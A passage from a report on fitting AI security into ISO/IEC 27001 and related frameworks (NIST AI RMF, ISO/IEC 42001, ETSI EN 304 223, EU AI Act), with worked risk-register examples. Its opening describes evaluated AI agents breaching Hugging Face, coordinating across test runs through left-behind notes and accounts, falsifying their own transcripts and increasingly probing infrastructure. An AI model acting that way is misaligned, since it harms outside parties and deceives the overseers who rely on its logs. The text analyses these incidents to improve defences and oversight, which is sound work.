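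A conventional review also had no obvious place for cooperation between separate test runs. The first message board at OpenAI required no break-in because the agents used permissions they already had. At AISI, one agent left public notes and accounts that later agents found and reused. A reviewer who checks each run separately could find no fault in the isolation between the agent and its host and still miss the channel between runs.

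Agents also tried to falsify the record of their own work. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Annex A already includes log protection (8.15), but the threat usually considered is tampering by intruders or administrators, not by the system under test.

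OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had rewarded forbidden probing of the infrastructure, and that the probing became more frequent as training continued. This was the hardest change to notice, because a review of network settings wouldn't reveal it. The settings could stay the same while the model became more likely to test them.

### Whether an agent can be a risk source

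ISO/IEC 27005 defines a risk source as any element that can give rise to risk, which includes an AI agent. The agent would count as a technical source, but the standard discusses intent only for human sources, and an assessor may think of a technical source as something like a failing disk. Unlike a disk, an agent can look for another way out of its test environment after someone blocks the first. For estimating likelihood, it therefore has more in common with a human attacker, even if nobody can say whether it intends anything.

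ISO/IEC 27090 offers little help here. According to ISO27001security, the committee started work on it in 2022, long before the incidents, and it focuses on threats to a system's owner, so it doesn't cover the harm to Hugging Face. NIST's taxonomy doesn't fit either, because no adversary was directing the agents. Neither document prevents an organisation from listing an agent as a risk source in its own assessment.

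Opinions differ on whether a threat model needs to treat the tested system as a threat source. One view is that the incidents were configuration failures. Anthropic calls its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Its models used only basic techniques, and AISI's agents never tried to break out of their sandbox. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation.

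The organisations' planned changes also consist largely of familiar controls:

- OpenAI is restricting network access, adding independent layers of isolation and setting up a clearer process for escalating incidents.
- Anthropic promised more monitoring of evaluations and stricter checks on its suppliers.
- AISI is introducing live monitoring and finer network controls, and will require a specific justification for internet access.

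These are the organisations' own accounts of their plans, and METR's review did not cover OpenAI's remediation.

On the other reading, agents are a new kind of risk source that needs its own profile. OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. The choice of model also seems to matter, even under similar conditions. At AISI, 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected, compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, a gap this large in that direction would appear only about 2 per cent of the time. However, the runs were not independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind.

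Anthropic's three models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered that its targets might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped its attack. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for an organisation that starts tens of thousands of agents. It would still have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. This is a rough illustration, since agents that depend on one another might not have organised an attack in such small numbers.

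Treating the incident as a configuration problem leads to the right controls, most of which already exist. But an assessor who records only "misconfigured network" has no reason to reassess the risk when a new model is deployed on the same network. A separate profile of the AI system would prompt that reassessment, and it fits the existing definition of a risk source. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what "motives" lay behind the worst ones and how training produced them. Those records would help assessors write better profiles.

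### Protecting the test environment

Few engineering firms will evaluate a frontier model, but many may soon hire a security company that uses AI agents for penetration tests. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously run their own agents against their defences. If the firm's contractor uses an agent to test the mail filter, control 8.34 applies directly because the filter is an operational system, and the firm and the contractor have to agree on the test beforehand.

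The attacker profile from the firm's threat model needs some different fields for this agent. The task and its scoring replace motive, because they determine what the agent works towards.

| Field | Entry for the testing agent | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Task and scoring | Get a harmless test file past the filter; a program checks delivery | Accept "no way found" as a valid result |
| Position | On the contractor's test machine, with credentials from the contractor | Issue new credentials for each run, with no access to other clients |
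| Reach | Anything the machine can connect to, including shared services | Have a person try to reach outside systems before the run |
| Other runs | Files and accounts that earlier agents left behind | Delete them, and give each run its own storage |
| Persistence | Keeps trying other routes until the time limit | Set a limit and watch long runs more closely |
| Stated scope | Only what the instructions say | Name the permitted systems and forbid contact with real people |
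| Record | Can write to its own transcript | Keep a second log where the agent can't reach it |
| Review | Contractor's judgement about one model version | Reassess after a new model, tool or time limit |

Clear instructions take little effort to write, and Anthropic thinks a prompt with an explicit scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. A technical limit on the network still has to enforce them, just as one has to enforce the assistant's system prompt. If the contractor invents a supplier for the test files, someone should check that no real company uses its name or web address.

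The firm also needs a rule for stopping. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The firm could put a stricter rule in the contract, under which any attempt to connect to a system not on the agreed list ends the run. Responders could then resume it only once they can explain why the agent made the attempt, even if they have already blocked the address.

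## Joining AI risk frameworks to a security management system

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had no part in the test. Under an ISMS, the organisation running such a test would normally assess that harm through its effects on the organisation itself, such as compensation or lost customers. AI risk frameworks include harm to outsiders directly. An organisation that adopts such a framework alongside its ISMS has to decide where threat modelling and security testing belong, and how to record an attack that harms several parties.

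### What the frameworks require and what they suggest

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), released in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks to individuals, organisations and society. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets requirements for an AI management system, which covers the responsible development and use of AI as an ISMS covers information security. ISO/IEC 23894:2023 gives guidance on managing AI risk and builds on ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard.

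| | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary outcomes, with suggested actions in a separate Playbook | Requirements for any organisation that claims conformity | Guidance only |
| Threat modelling | Map function | AI risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), by any suitable method | Risk identification and analysis |
| Security testing | Measure function, item 2.7 | Verification and validation (A.6.2.4), monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Monitoring and review |
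| Treatment | Manage function | Clause 6.1.3, with a statement of applicability | Risk treatment |
| Harm to outsiders | Part of the definition of risk | Risk assessment, plus an impact assessment (6.1.4) | Separate analysis for the business, individuals and society |

The AI RMF has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. Map covers a system's purpose, the people it could affect and the parts that come from suppliers, so a threat model fits here. Measure covers testing and other assessment, and Manage covers prioritising and responding to risks.

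Under item 2.7 of the Measure function, an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system "as identified in the MAP function" (quoted in CLS Labs, *NIST AI RMF Playbook Contribution April 2026*, 2026). The test therefore depends on the threat model. If nobody listed prompt injection under Map, the organisation could complete item 2.7 without testing for it, just as it could leave prompt injection out of an ISO/IEC 27001 assessment.

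The Playbook has more detail, all of it optional. A copy on myctrl.tools lists red-team exercises under adversarial or stress conditions, along with metrics such as incident response times and "time-to-bypass", which is roughly how long an attacker needs to defeat a protection. The engineering firm could use time-to-bypass because its attacker profile gives the extortion gang two weeks. NIST's options for responding to a risk are mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting it, which a security manager will recognise. NIST also lets organisations follow existing guidelines for risk criteria and tolerances, so the firm doesn't need a completely new procedure to use the AI RMF.

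Risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same steps as under ISO/IEC 27001, but it must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. Clause 6.1.4 also requires an AI system impact assessment of how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. The organisation must then consider the result in its risk assessment.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, the AI life cycle, and information for users. Few of them deal mainly with security, so the annex can't replace the one in ISO/IEC 27001. Under both standards, an organisation may leave out a control if it gives a reason. The control on verification and validation requires the organisation to define and document measures, but doesn't require attacks on the system. Clause 8.3 comes closer to a duty to test, because it requires the organisation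 to verify that its risk treatment is effective. If the firm treats prompt injection by blocking the assistant's outgoing mail, it has to check that the block works. It can use a red team or a simpler test.

ISO/IEC 23894 adds no requirements, but its recommendation to analyse effects on the business, individuals and society separately is useful even to a firm that does not plan to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

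### A credit model that scores 6 or 15

In a hypothetical case, a lender trains its credit model on repayment records from several data suppliers. One supplier belongs to a company that sells expensive loans to people other lenders reject. The company falsifies that supplier's records so that tenants of three housing estates look less likely to repay, and the lender's model wrongly rejects 400 creditworthy applicants a year. This is data poisoning by an attacker with a clear motive and easy access to the training data.

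The lender loses about €150 in profit on each rejected applicant, or €60,000 a year. On its scale, a loss below €100,000 has a consequence of 2. With a likelihood of 3, the risk level is 6. The lender accepts this risk because the level is below its threshold of 12.

Each applicant pays about €1,200 more for a loan elsewhere, which adds up to €480,000. The applicants all come from the same three estates, so the rejections may also amount to discrimination. An assessor could reasonably rate the consequence 5 on a scale for harm to people. The likelihood is still 3 because the attack is the same. The risk level is therefore 15, and the lender has to treat the risk.

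An ISMS can include the applicants' harm indirectly, as a fine or lawsuit against the lender. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a regulator discovers the rejections and the case would cost the lender €3 million, the expected cost is €300,000. This raises the lender's total loss to €360,000 and the consequence to 3. The risk level is then 9, still below the threshold. This method would also lower the lender's rating if the rejections became harder to discover, although the applicants would be no better off.

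ISO/IEC 27001 prescribes no scale, so the lender could instead include harm to individuals in its ISMS criteria and assign the higher rating on that basis. The requirement to consider the applicants, however, comes from ISO/IEC 42001.

Conversely, if a competitor stole the credit model, the lender might lose years of work while its applicants noticed nothing. Some harm involves no security failure. For example, a model trained on accurate records can still treat a group unfairly. MeriTalk, reporting on NIST's plans for incident response, similarly says that a technically secure system can cause harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions.

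The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has written a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). The framework has separate components for cybersecurity, compliance, privacy and testing. The poisoned records would be a cybersecurity matter, but their effect on the applicants would probably fall under compliance.

### How far AI governance documents work as security guidance

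Some organisations use AI governance documents as if they were security standards. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this works by auditing three of them line by line: the AI RMF, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It does not cover ISO/IEC 42001.

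Five researchers read each document independently and recorded a "security concern" wherever a recommendation, carried out as written, could weaken security. Their agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The researchers gave each concern one of four root causes, a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset, chosen mainly from the most serious concerns, and kept a concern only if at least three of them accepted it.

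The audit found 136 concerns. Its best-known figures are the percentages of risks that each document supposedly leaves "unaddressed":

| Document | Concerns | Reported as unaddressed | Rated high or extremely high, from the counts in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 69% | 49 (63%) |
| ALTAI | 28 | 75% | 17 (61%) |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 80% | 19 (63%) |

The formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. No step checks whether the document deals with a concern elsewhere, so "unaddressed" is the wrong word for the result. The ICO's 80 per cent would therefore mean that four in five concerns are serious, but the abstract presents it as the share of serious concerns that remain unresolved.

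The paper's own counts don't produce the headline figures either. They give almost the same percentage for all three documents (last column), so the ICO toolkit no longer stands out as the worst. The discussion section gives another figure for the AI RMF, 56 per cent, and one table swaps the counts for the AI RMF and ALTAI.

The Root Cause Vulnerability Score measures less than its name suggests. It is the share of the total risk score that belongs to one root cause. These shares always add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of root causes. That is 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three root causes, and 0.25 for the other frameworks, which have four.

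The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk score, and adds up the results. If all concerns had the same risk score, the two shares would be equal and the index would be a sum of squares. For ALTAI, with 19, 5 and 4 concerns under its three root causes, this gives

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51,

which is the value in the paper. The same shortcut also reproduces the values for the AI RMF (0.29) and the ICO toolkit (0.30). The index therefore shows how strongly the concerns cluster under one root cause. ALTAI's high value is no evidence that attackers have more ways into a system whose developers follow it.

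The list of concerns is more useful than the metrics. In the AI RMF, for example, Madhavan and colleagues found no definition of "acceptable limits", no clear point at which a system exceeds the organisation's risk tolerance, and vague instructions for retiring third-party models. They acknowledge that none of the three documents was written as a security standard, that their ratings are subjective, and that they assessed each document in isolation.

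The isolation matters most for a firm that already has an ISMS. The ISMS's risk criteria can define the acceptable limits, its supplier controls can cover the retired model, and its logging control can specify what to record. The study is a good argument against using the AI RMF in place of an ISMS, but it doesn't show that the same gaps remain when a firm uses both.

### NIST's unfinished revisions

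NIST is revising the AI RMF, but version 1.0 is still current. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). These deletions don't concern security, so they give no reason to expect changes to item 2.7. They could matter more for harm to people outside the organisation. A lender that relies on the AI RMF to justify its criteria for judging discrimination should copy those criteria into its own documents and record which edition it used.

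NIST is also preparing supplements for particular uses. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines one for operators of critical infrastructure, but it is so far only a concept note.

The Cyber AI Profile is more relevant to an ISMS because it adds AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The three focus areas in the preliminary draft of December 2025 are Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). The engineering firm's mail filter belongs under both Secure and Defend, because it needs protection and also defends the firm. An assessor who treats it only as a defence could easily overlook possible attacks on its model.

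The profile has moved slowly since the comment period ended on 30 January 2026. American Banker expected a full public draft later that year, in *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*. NIST held three working sessions in April and May, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November. The profile's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "super intelligence" the federal term for AI. Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name*.

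A draft profile creates no obligation, but the law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in a January 2026 client alert that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark for diligence. A company can use the draft as a checklist now, provided it records which draft it used and doesn't claim to comply with a finished document.

### One risk register or two

An organisation with an ISMS and an AI risk framework can record all its risks in one register, or keep linked registers for security risks and AI risks.

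A joint register lists each attack only once, so the lender's assessors estimate the likelihood of falsified records once, and a new test result changes one entry. With two registers, the security team could rate the attack 3 and the AI team 1 without either noticing. A joint register also makes side effects easier to see. For instance, if the lender keeps more applicant data to check for poisoning, a later data leak would do more harm.

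Separate registers make it easier to give each risk a suitable owner. The lender's head of IT security may have the authority to accept a loss of €60,000, but probably not to accept that 400 people pay too much for their loans. The registers also cover different risks. A stolen laptop may have nothing to do with AI, and an AI system can make unfair decisions from accurate data without being attacked. Separate registers also help with confidentiality. Few people should see the security register because it lists unfixed weaknesses, whereas a consumer group's views may improve the assessment of effects on applicants.

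NIST's recent drafts lean towards linking AI risk with other technology risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) describes how risk registers for information and communications technology can feed one risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), includes AI among the areas covered, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. NIST is accepting comments until 7 December 2026. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a split for incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

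However, combining the registers at enterprise level can hide harm to people outside the organisation. NIST wants organisations to express risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. The applicants' €480,000 isn't the lender's money, so the financial figure would exclude it. It would count only if the lender regards fair lending as part of its mission or expects damage to its reputation. The enterprise profile therefore needs a separate field for harm to others.

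A joint register has the same problem if it combines the two ratings into one number. The average of 6 and 15 is 10.5, so the lender would accept the risk. The lender should keep a separate column for each consequence and treat the risk if either rating is above the threshold.

One register with a second consequence column is enough for the engineering firm, because it has only two AI systems and the worst outcomes mostly concern its own drawings. The column would still be useful for the assistant, since a false statement in an email could lead a subcontractor to build the wrong part. Two linked registers suit the lender better because it makes decisions about thousands of people. The table shows how the lender could record the falsified data.

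| Field | Security register | AI risk register |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scenario | C-17: a supplier falsifies repayment records | C-17 |
| Shared likelihood | 3 | 3 |
| Consequence | 2 (lost profit) | 5 (overcharged applicants, possible discrimination) |
| Owner | Head of IT security | Head of lending |
| Treatment | Compare a sample of records with a second source | Have a person review rejections from areas where they rise suddenly |
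| Test | Add falsified records to a copy of the training data and count the changed decisions | Use the same test, but measure which applicants the model rejects |

The lender needs a rule that any change to the scenario or its likelihood triggers a review of both entries. Otherwise the links will soon be out of date. The same test can serve the second register with little extra work, as long as the testers record from the start who was affected. A report that gives only the number of changed decisions would not help the head of lending.

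### Processes that ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 can share

ISO uses a common structure for its management system standards, so clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 have the same main headings and much of the same wording. An organisation can therefore run many processes once for both.

| Process | What the organisation can share | What it should keep separate |
|---|---|---|
| Document control (7.5) | One system for approval, versions and access | Two statements of applicability; the AI impact assessments |
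| Internal audit (9.2) | One programme, with joint interviews and samples | Criteria and findings for each standard |
| Management review (9.3) | One meeting and one set of minutes | Agenda items and decisions for each system |
| Corrective action (10.2) | One log and one analysis of causes | A check of the effects on security and on people |

Sharing saves the most work where the same people would otherwise answer the same questions twice. The standards remain separate, each with its own certificate, and the two systems may differ in scope. If the engineering firm's ISMS covers the whole company but its AI management system covers only the filter and the assistant, the auditor has to state in the report which system each finding concerns.

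In a joint management review, security can take up most of the meeting, leaving managers to approve the AI items in the last five minutes. The firm can prevent this by requiring a recorded decision on each AI risk above the threshold. It also needs auditors who know both security and AI risk, or two auditors who cover both between them, because someone trained only in security may check that a control exists without considering whom the system could harm.

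An auditor could, for example, start with the entry in which the head of the design office accepted the assistant's remaining risks. For ISO/IEC 27001, the auditor would check that this person had the authority to accept them and that the assistant's "send" function is still off. For ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor would use the same entry to check whether anyone had assessed how a false summary or draft could affect a subcontractor.

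## What European standards and certificates require as evidence

An auditor can check the register entry for the engineering firm's email assistant to confirm that the right person accepted the risk and that the "send" function is still off. This is evidence about the firm's procedures. A customer or regulator may also want evidence about the assistant itself, such as the results of attacks on it. European standards and the EU's AI Act call for both kinds of evidence, but do not always make them mandatory.

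### What ETSI EN 304 223 makes compulsory

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets minimum requirements for AI systems intended for deployment. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

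The standard divides most duties between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy or maintain it. The engineering firm is the system operator for both of its systems, and its vendors are the developers. A lender that trains and uses its own credit model is both a developer and a system operator.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table separates the two for the provisions most closely related to threat modelling and testing.

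| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Analyse threats and manage security risks; repeat this when someone adds or changes a setting | Review the threat model regularly and include AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference |
| Testing | The developer tests before release, the operator before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills; the developer shares its findings |
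| Unresolved threats | The developer informs the operator, who informs the end-users | Describe the risk, its possible impact and the recommended response in detail |
| Released models | Re-run evaluations on models intended for use | The developer helps operators evaluate changes, for example through preview access |
| Updates | The operator tells end-users before it updates a model | The developer treats a major update as a new version and tests it again |
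| External providers | Carry out due diligence | Ensure that the provider follows the standard |

The provision on threat analysis, read alone, would let a developer claim conformity with a threat model that omits data poisoning. The provision's examples don't even include prompt injection, although ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Another provision closes much of this gap by requiring developers and operators to design and implement AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks. A developer can hardly show this without listing those attacks. But ETSI doesn't specify how strong an attack the system must withstand, and it accepts that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk despite their controls.

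Independent testers are recommended but not required, so a vendor can have the people who built the product test it. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had done well in their developers' own evaluations before adaptive attacks broke them. The firm should therefore ask who ran a test as well as what the result was.

#### Threats that the developer can't resolve

The duty to pass on unresolved threats clearly applies to prompt injection. The assistant's vendor can't remove the weakness, so it has to tell the firm, which can then include it in its own threat model. The firm also has to tell the employees who use the assistant. Only the duty to inform is compulsory, so a single sentence in the vendor's manual might satisfy it. A useful notice would identify the kinds of content that can carry an instruction and the functions that the firm should switch off. The vendor has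 already left several of the firm's questions unanswered, so the firm could require this level of detail in the contract.

#### Re-running evaluations and handling updates

Operators as well as developers must re-run evaluations. ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations, and it only advises the developer to share its findings, so an operator may have to repeat tests it has never seen. The engineering firm can use its own fixed set of earlier attacks for this.

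The standard is weaker on updates. If the firm lets the assistant send replies, it has changed a setting and must repeat the threat modelling. If the vendor replaces the whole model, the standard only recommends a full new security evaluation, and ETSI doesn't define the "major" updates this applies to. The vendor must still test every model it releases in some way, but it could call each monthly update of the mail filter minor and run a short check. The firm's own rule is stricter because it calls for a retest after every model update.

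#### The conformity assessment

Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a system withstands adversarial attacks or whether a test was adequate. ETSI refers them to TS 104 216, a companion specification for evaluating AI systems against EN 304 223. A January 2026 article on Wired-Gov described TS 104 216 as still in development, so ETSI published the standard before its assessment method was ready.

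ETSI has used the same arrangement for internet-connected consumer devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains that a technical specification gives assessors a method for checking products against ETSI's baseline, and cites the German cybersecurity agency's view that this method makes test results comparable. Comparable results will be harder to achieve for AI because resistance to prompt injection depends on the attacker's skill and the number of attempts, whereas an assessor can check directly whether a camera has an easily guessed password.

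The AI Standards Hub expects EN 304 223 to make it easier to produce evidence for audits and due diligence. The standard can already help if an organisation uses the table's first column as a list of documents to request. A bare statement that a product "conforms to EN 304 223" provides much less evidence, because it doesn't show which recommendations the vendor followed or how anyone judged whether the product met the requirements.

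### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes a legal duty, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include the lender's credit model, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but probably not the engineering firm's filter and assistant.

A guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces Article 15. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life cycle. Under paragraph 5, the system must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks through data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion, breaches of confidentiality and model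 flaws. Paragraph 5 doesn't name prompt injection, but prompt injection is clearly an attempt to alter a system's outputs.

For the supplier that falsifies repayment records, the lender might choose these measures:

- *Prevent:* limit the share of training records that comes from any one supplier.
- *Detect:* compare a sample of records with a second source.
- *Respond:* stop using the supplier's data and send affected applications to a person.
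- *Resolve:* remove the false records and retrain the model.
- *Control:* have a person review rejections in areas where they suddenly rise, so that fewer applicants suffer if the other measures fail.

#### A control in place and a risk reduced

Assurance under ISO/IEC 27001 is mainly control-based. An auditor checks that the lender identified the risk, chose the comparison of records as a control, and carries it out as planned. Article 15 imposes an outcome-based duty, so the model must actually be resilient enough.

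Suppose the lender repeats its poisoning test after introducing the measures, and the number of creditworthy applicants it wrongly rejects falls from 400 a year to 40. An ISMS auditor could be satisfied with the records of the monthly comparison. Under Article 15, someone also has to judge whether 40 is acceptable, and that judgement would be different if the number were still 390, even if the records were perfect.

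The lender's own risk appetite also matters less. In its ISMS, the lender could accept the poisoning risk at level 6 because its own loss was small. Even EN 304 223 lets operators consider cost and corporate risk tolerance when choosing controls. But AESIA ties the cybersecurity measures for high-risk systems to the risks to people's rights and freedoms, so a small loss for the lender is a poor reason to leave applicants exposed.

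The two approaches overlap. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to evaluate whether its ISMS is effective, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists types of measure as well as the outcome. The Act requires an appropriate level of resilience rather than immunity, but it gives no number for that level, so providers are waiting for a standard that makes it more specific.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

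The standard meant to support Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is drafting it. On 7 May 2026, the draft entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, according to the catalogue entry for its Slovenian edition. The German public comment period ran until 15 July, according to DIN. That month, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the standard as under development. The planned publication date is 12 January 2027.

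The draft covers circumstances and assets, then vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and finally measures, testing and documentation, an order that will be familiar to a security manager. The measures follow the five verbs in Article 15, with a separate set for each type of attack. The testing clause covers poisoning, evasion, confidentiality and red teaming, and has headings for life-cycle triggers, attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria. A tester would therefore have to state much of what an AML threat model contains.

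The scope statement refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Judging by the contents list, the section on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to set a numerical threshold for every attack and type of system. Threats to generative AI take up at most about a page, compared with several for evasion or confidentiality attacks. The draft also lets providers use alternative measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify those measures in the technical documentation.

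The draft uses "measure" roughly as ISO/IEC 27001 uses "control", and reserves "control" for measures that limit or manage the consequences of an attack. Several of its definitions come from the superseded 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000.

The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, and an informative annex only recommends including AI in the ISMS. An ISMS can therefore supply much of the surrounding protection, but the provider still needs evidence about the AI-specific attacks and has to use the results in the AI system's overall risk management. The draft standard for that process, prEN 18228, is even further behind. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a comment period from 11 September to 11 November 2026.

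#### From publication to legal effect

CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their AI standards by skipping the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. Under this exceptional procedure, the committee does not address the enquiry comments until the next version. If prEN 18282 follows this procedure, its first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already reported.

Publication alone won't give the standard legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, has the reference published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

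Slow progress on standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of these duties to the availability of harmonised standards and other support, according to the European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025). The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the credit model, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

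### Spanish advice before the standards exist

AESIA published its cybersecurity guide on 10 December 2025 to help companies prepare in the meantime. The guide isn't legally binding, and the agency plans to update it as standards and the law develop. It names ISO/IEC 27001 as a basis for information security and adds advice on AI-specific attacks.

A provider following the guide lists its assets and the people who work with them, identifies vulnerabilities, and develops a "rigorous threat model" that considers harm to people's rights. It then assigns a control to each vulnerability and records its reasoning in the technical documentation. In the guide, "unauthorised third parties" includes insiders who act outside their role.

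One of its examples is a biometric system that records employees' attendance. An employee could swap the labels in the training data to register as a colleague, or wear a T-shirt with a pattern that makes the camera identify the wrong person. The provider looks for poisoned samples during training, attacks the finished system regularly, and plans quarterly internal reviews and a yearly external audit.

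The guide's lists of controls are no substitute for these tests. For example, the guide recommends countering evasion with defensive distillation, in which developers train a second model on the first one's outputs. Carlini and Wagner had already broken this defence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). A provider could install and fully document the recommended control and still have a model that is easy to evade. AESIA also recommends red teaming and tests with current attack tools, which should reveal the problem if the testers adapt their attacks to the defence.

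AESIA suggests contract clauses that require suppliers to have ISO/IEC 27001 certification or an equivalent. It also lists periodic audits, security tests with deadlines for repairs, and incident plans. The certificate gives a buyer less information about the model than any of these other measures.

### From a certificate to a secure AI system

Suppose the vendor of the engineering firm's assistant answers the remaining security questions by sending its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The certificate attests that an independent body audited the vendor's management system and found it met the standard. The firm would need at least four more premises to conclude that the assistant is secure.

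| Premise | Why it may fail | What the firm can request |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant was in scope | The scope may cover only the vendor's offices and data centre, or stop where another company's model begins | The scope statement and a list of subcontractors |
| The vendor identified AI threats | Its assessors may not know about prompt injection, and the auditor may not ask | The relevant part of the threat model or statement of applicability |
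| Someone tested the controls against those threats | A record of security testing may refer only to passwords and servers | Test conditions, number of attempts and failures |
| The firm uses the version they tested | The vendor may have replaced the model since | Version numbers and notice of changes |

The scope is the easiest to check, because a certificate normally states it. The second premise is harder to check, because auditors work from samples and may never open the assistant's risk assessment. Even if they do, they have no list of AI attacks in ISO/IEC 27001 to compare it with.

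The auditor can confirm that the vendor has a testing process and follows it. Judging whether 300 emails were enough, or whether the testers adapted their attacks, requires different skills and much more time.

Audit findings become less certain as an AI system changes. A certificate usually runs for three years, with an audit about once a year. A vendor that updates its model monthly releases 36 versions in that time, and only a few of them are in use when an auditor visits. ETSI (2026) considers audits at a single point in time insufficient for AI systems that keep changing, and has published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment. Continuous checks can show whether the current version still meets set criteria, but someone still has to choose criteria that would reveal an attack.

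Uncertainty about the premises also compounds. If the firm is 80 per cent sure of the first, and 80 per cent sure of each later one given those before it, it can be only about 41 per cent sure (0.8⁴) that all four hold.

Even then, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the vendor accepts residual risk by its own criteria, while most of the loss from a stolen drawing falls on the engineering firm. The vendor could identify prompt injection as a risk, test for it, find that 6 of 15 campaigns succeed, and accept that result without violating ISO/IEC 27001. The firm therefore also needs to know which risks the vendor accepted. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is similarly limited because it covers an AI management system, not a particular model.

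### What certifiers can reply

A certification body could fairly reply that it never claimed to certify the assistant, even if a buyer takes an ISMS certificate to mean that the AI is secure. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars organisations from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms.

Certifiers can also argue that the management system matters more for AI than for most software, because test results go out of date. A vendor that assigns responsibility, records incidents and retests after changes may protect its customers better over three years than one with an excellent test report but no procedure for the next version. If the assistant is in scope but the vendor never assessed its risks, an auditor who notices can report a nonconformity, which the vendor must correct to keep its certificate.

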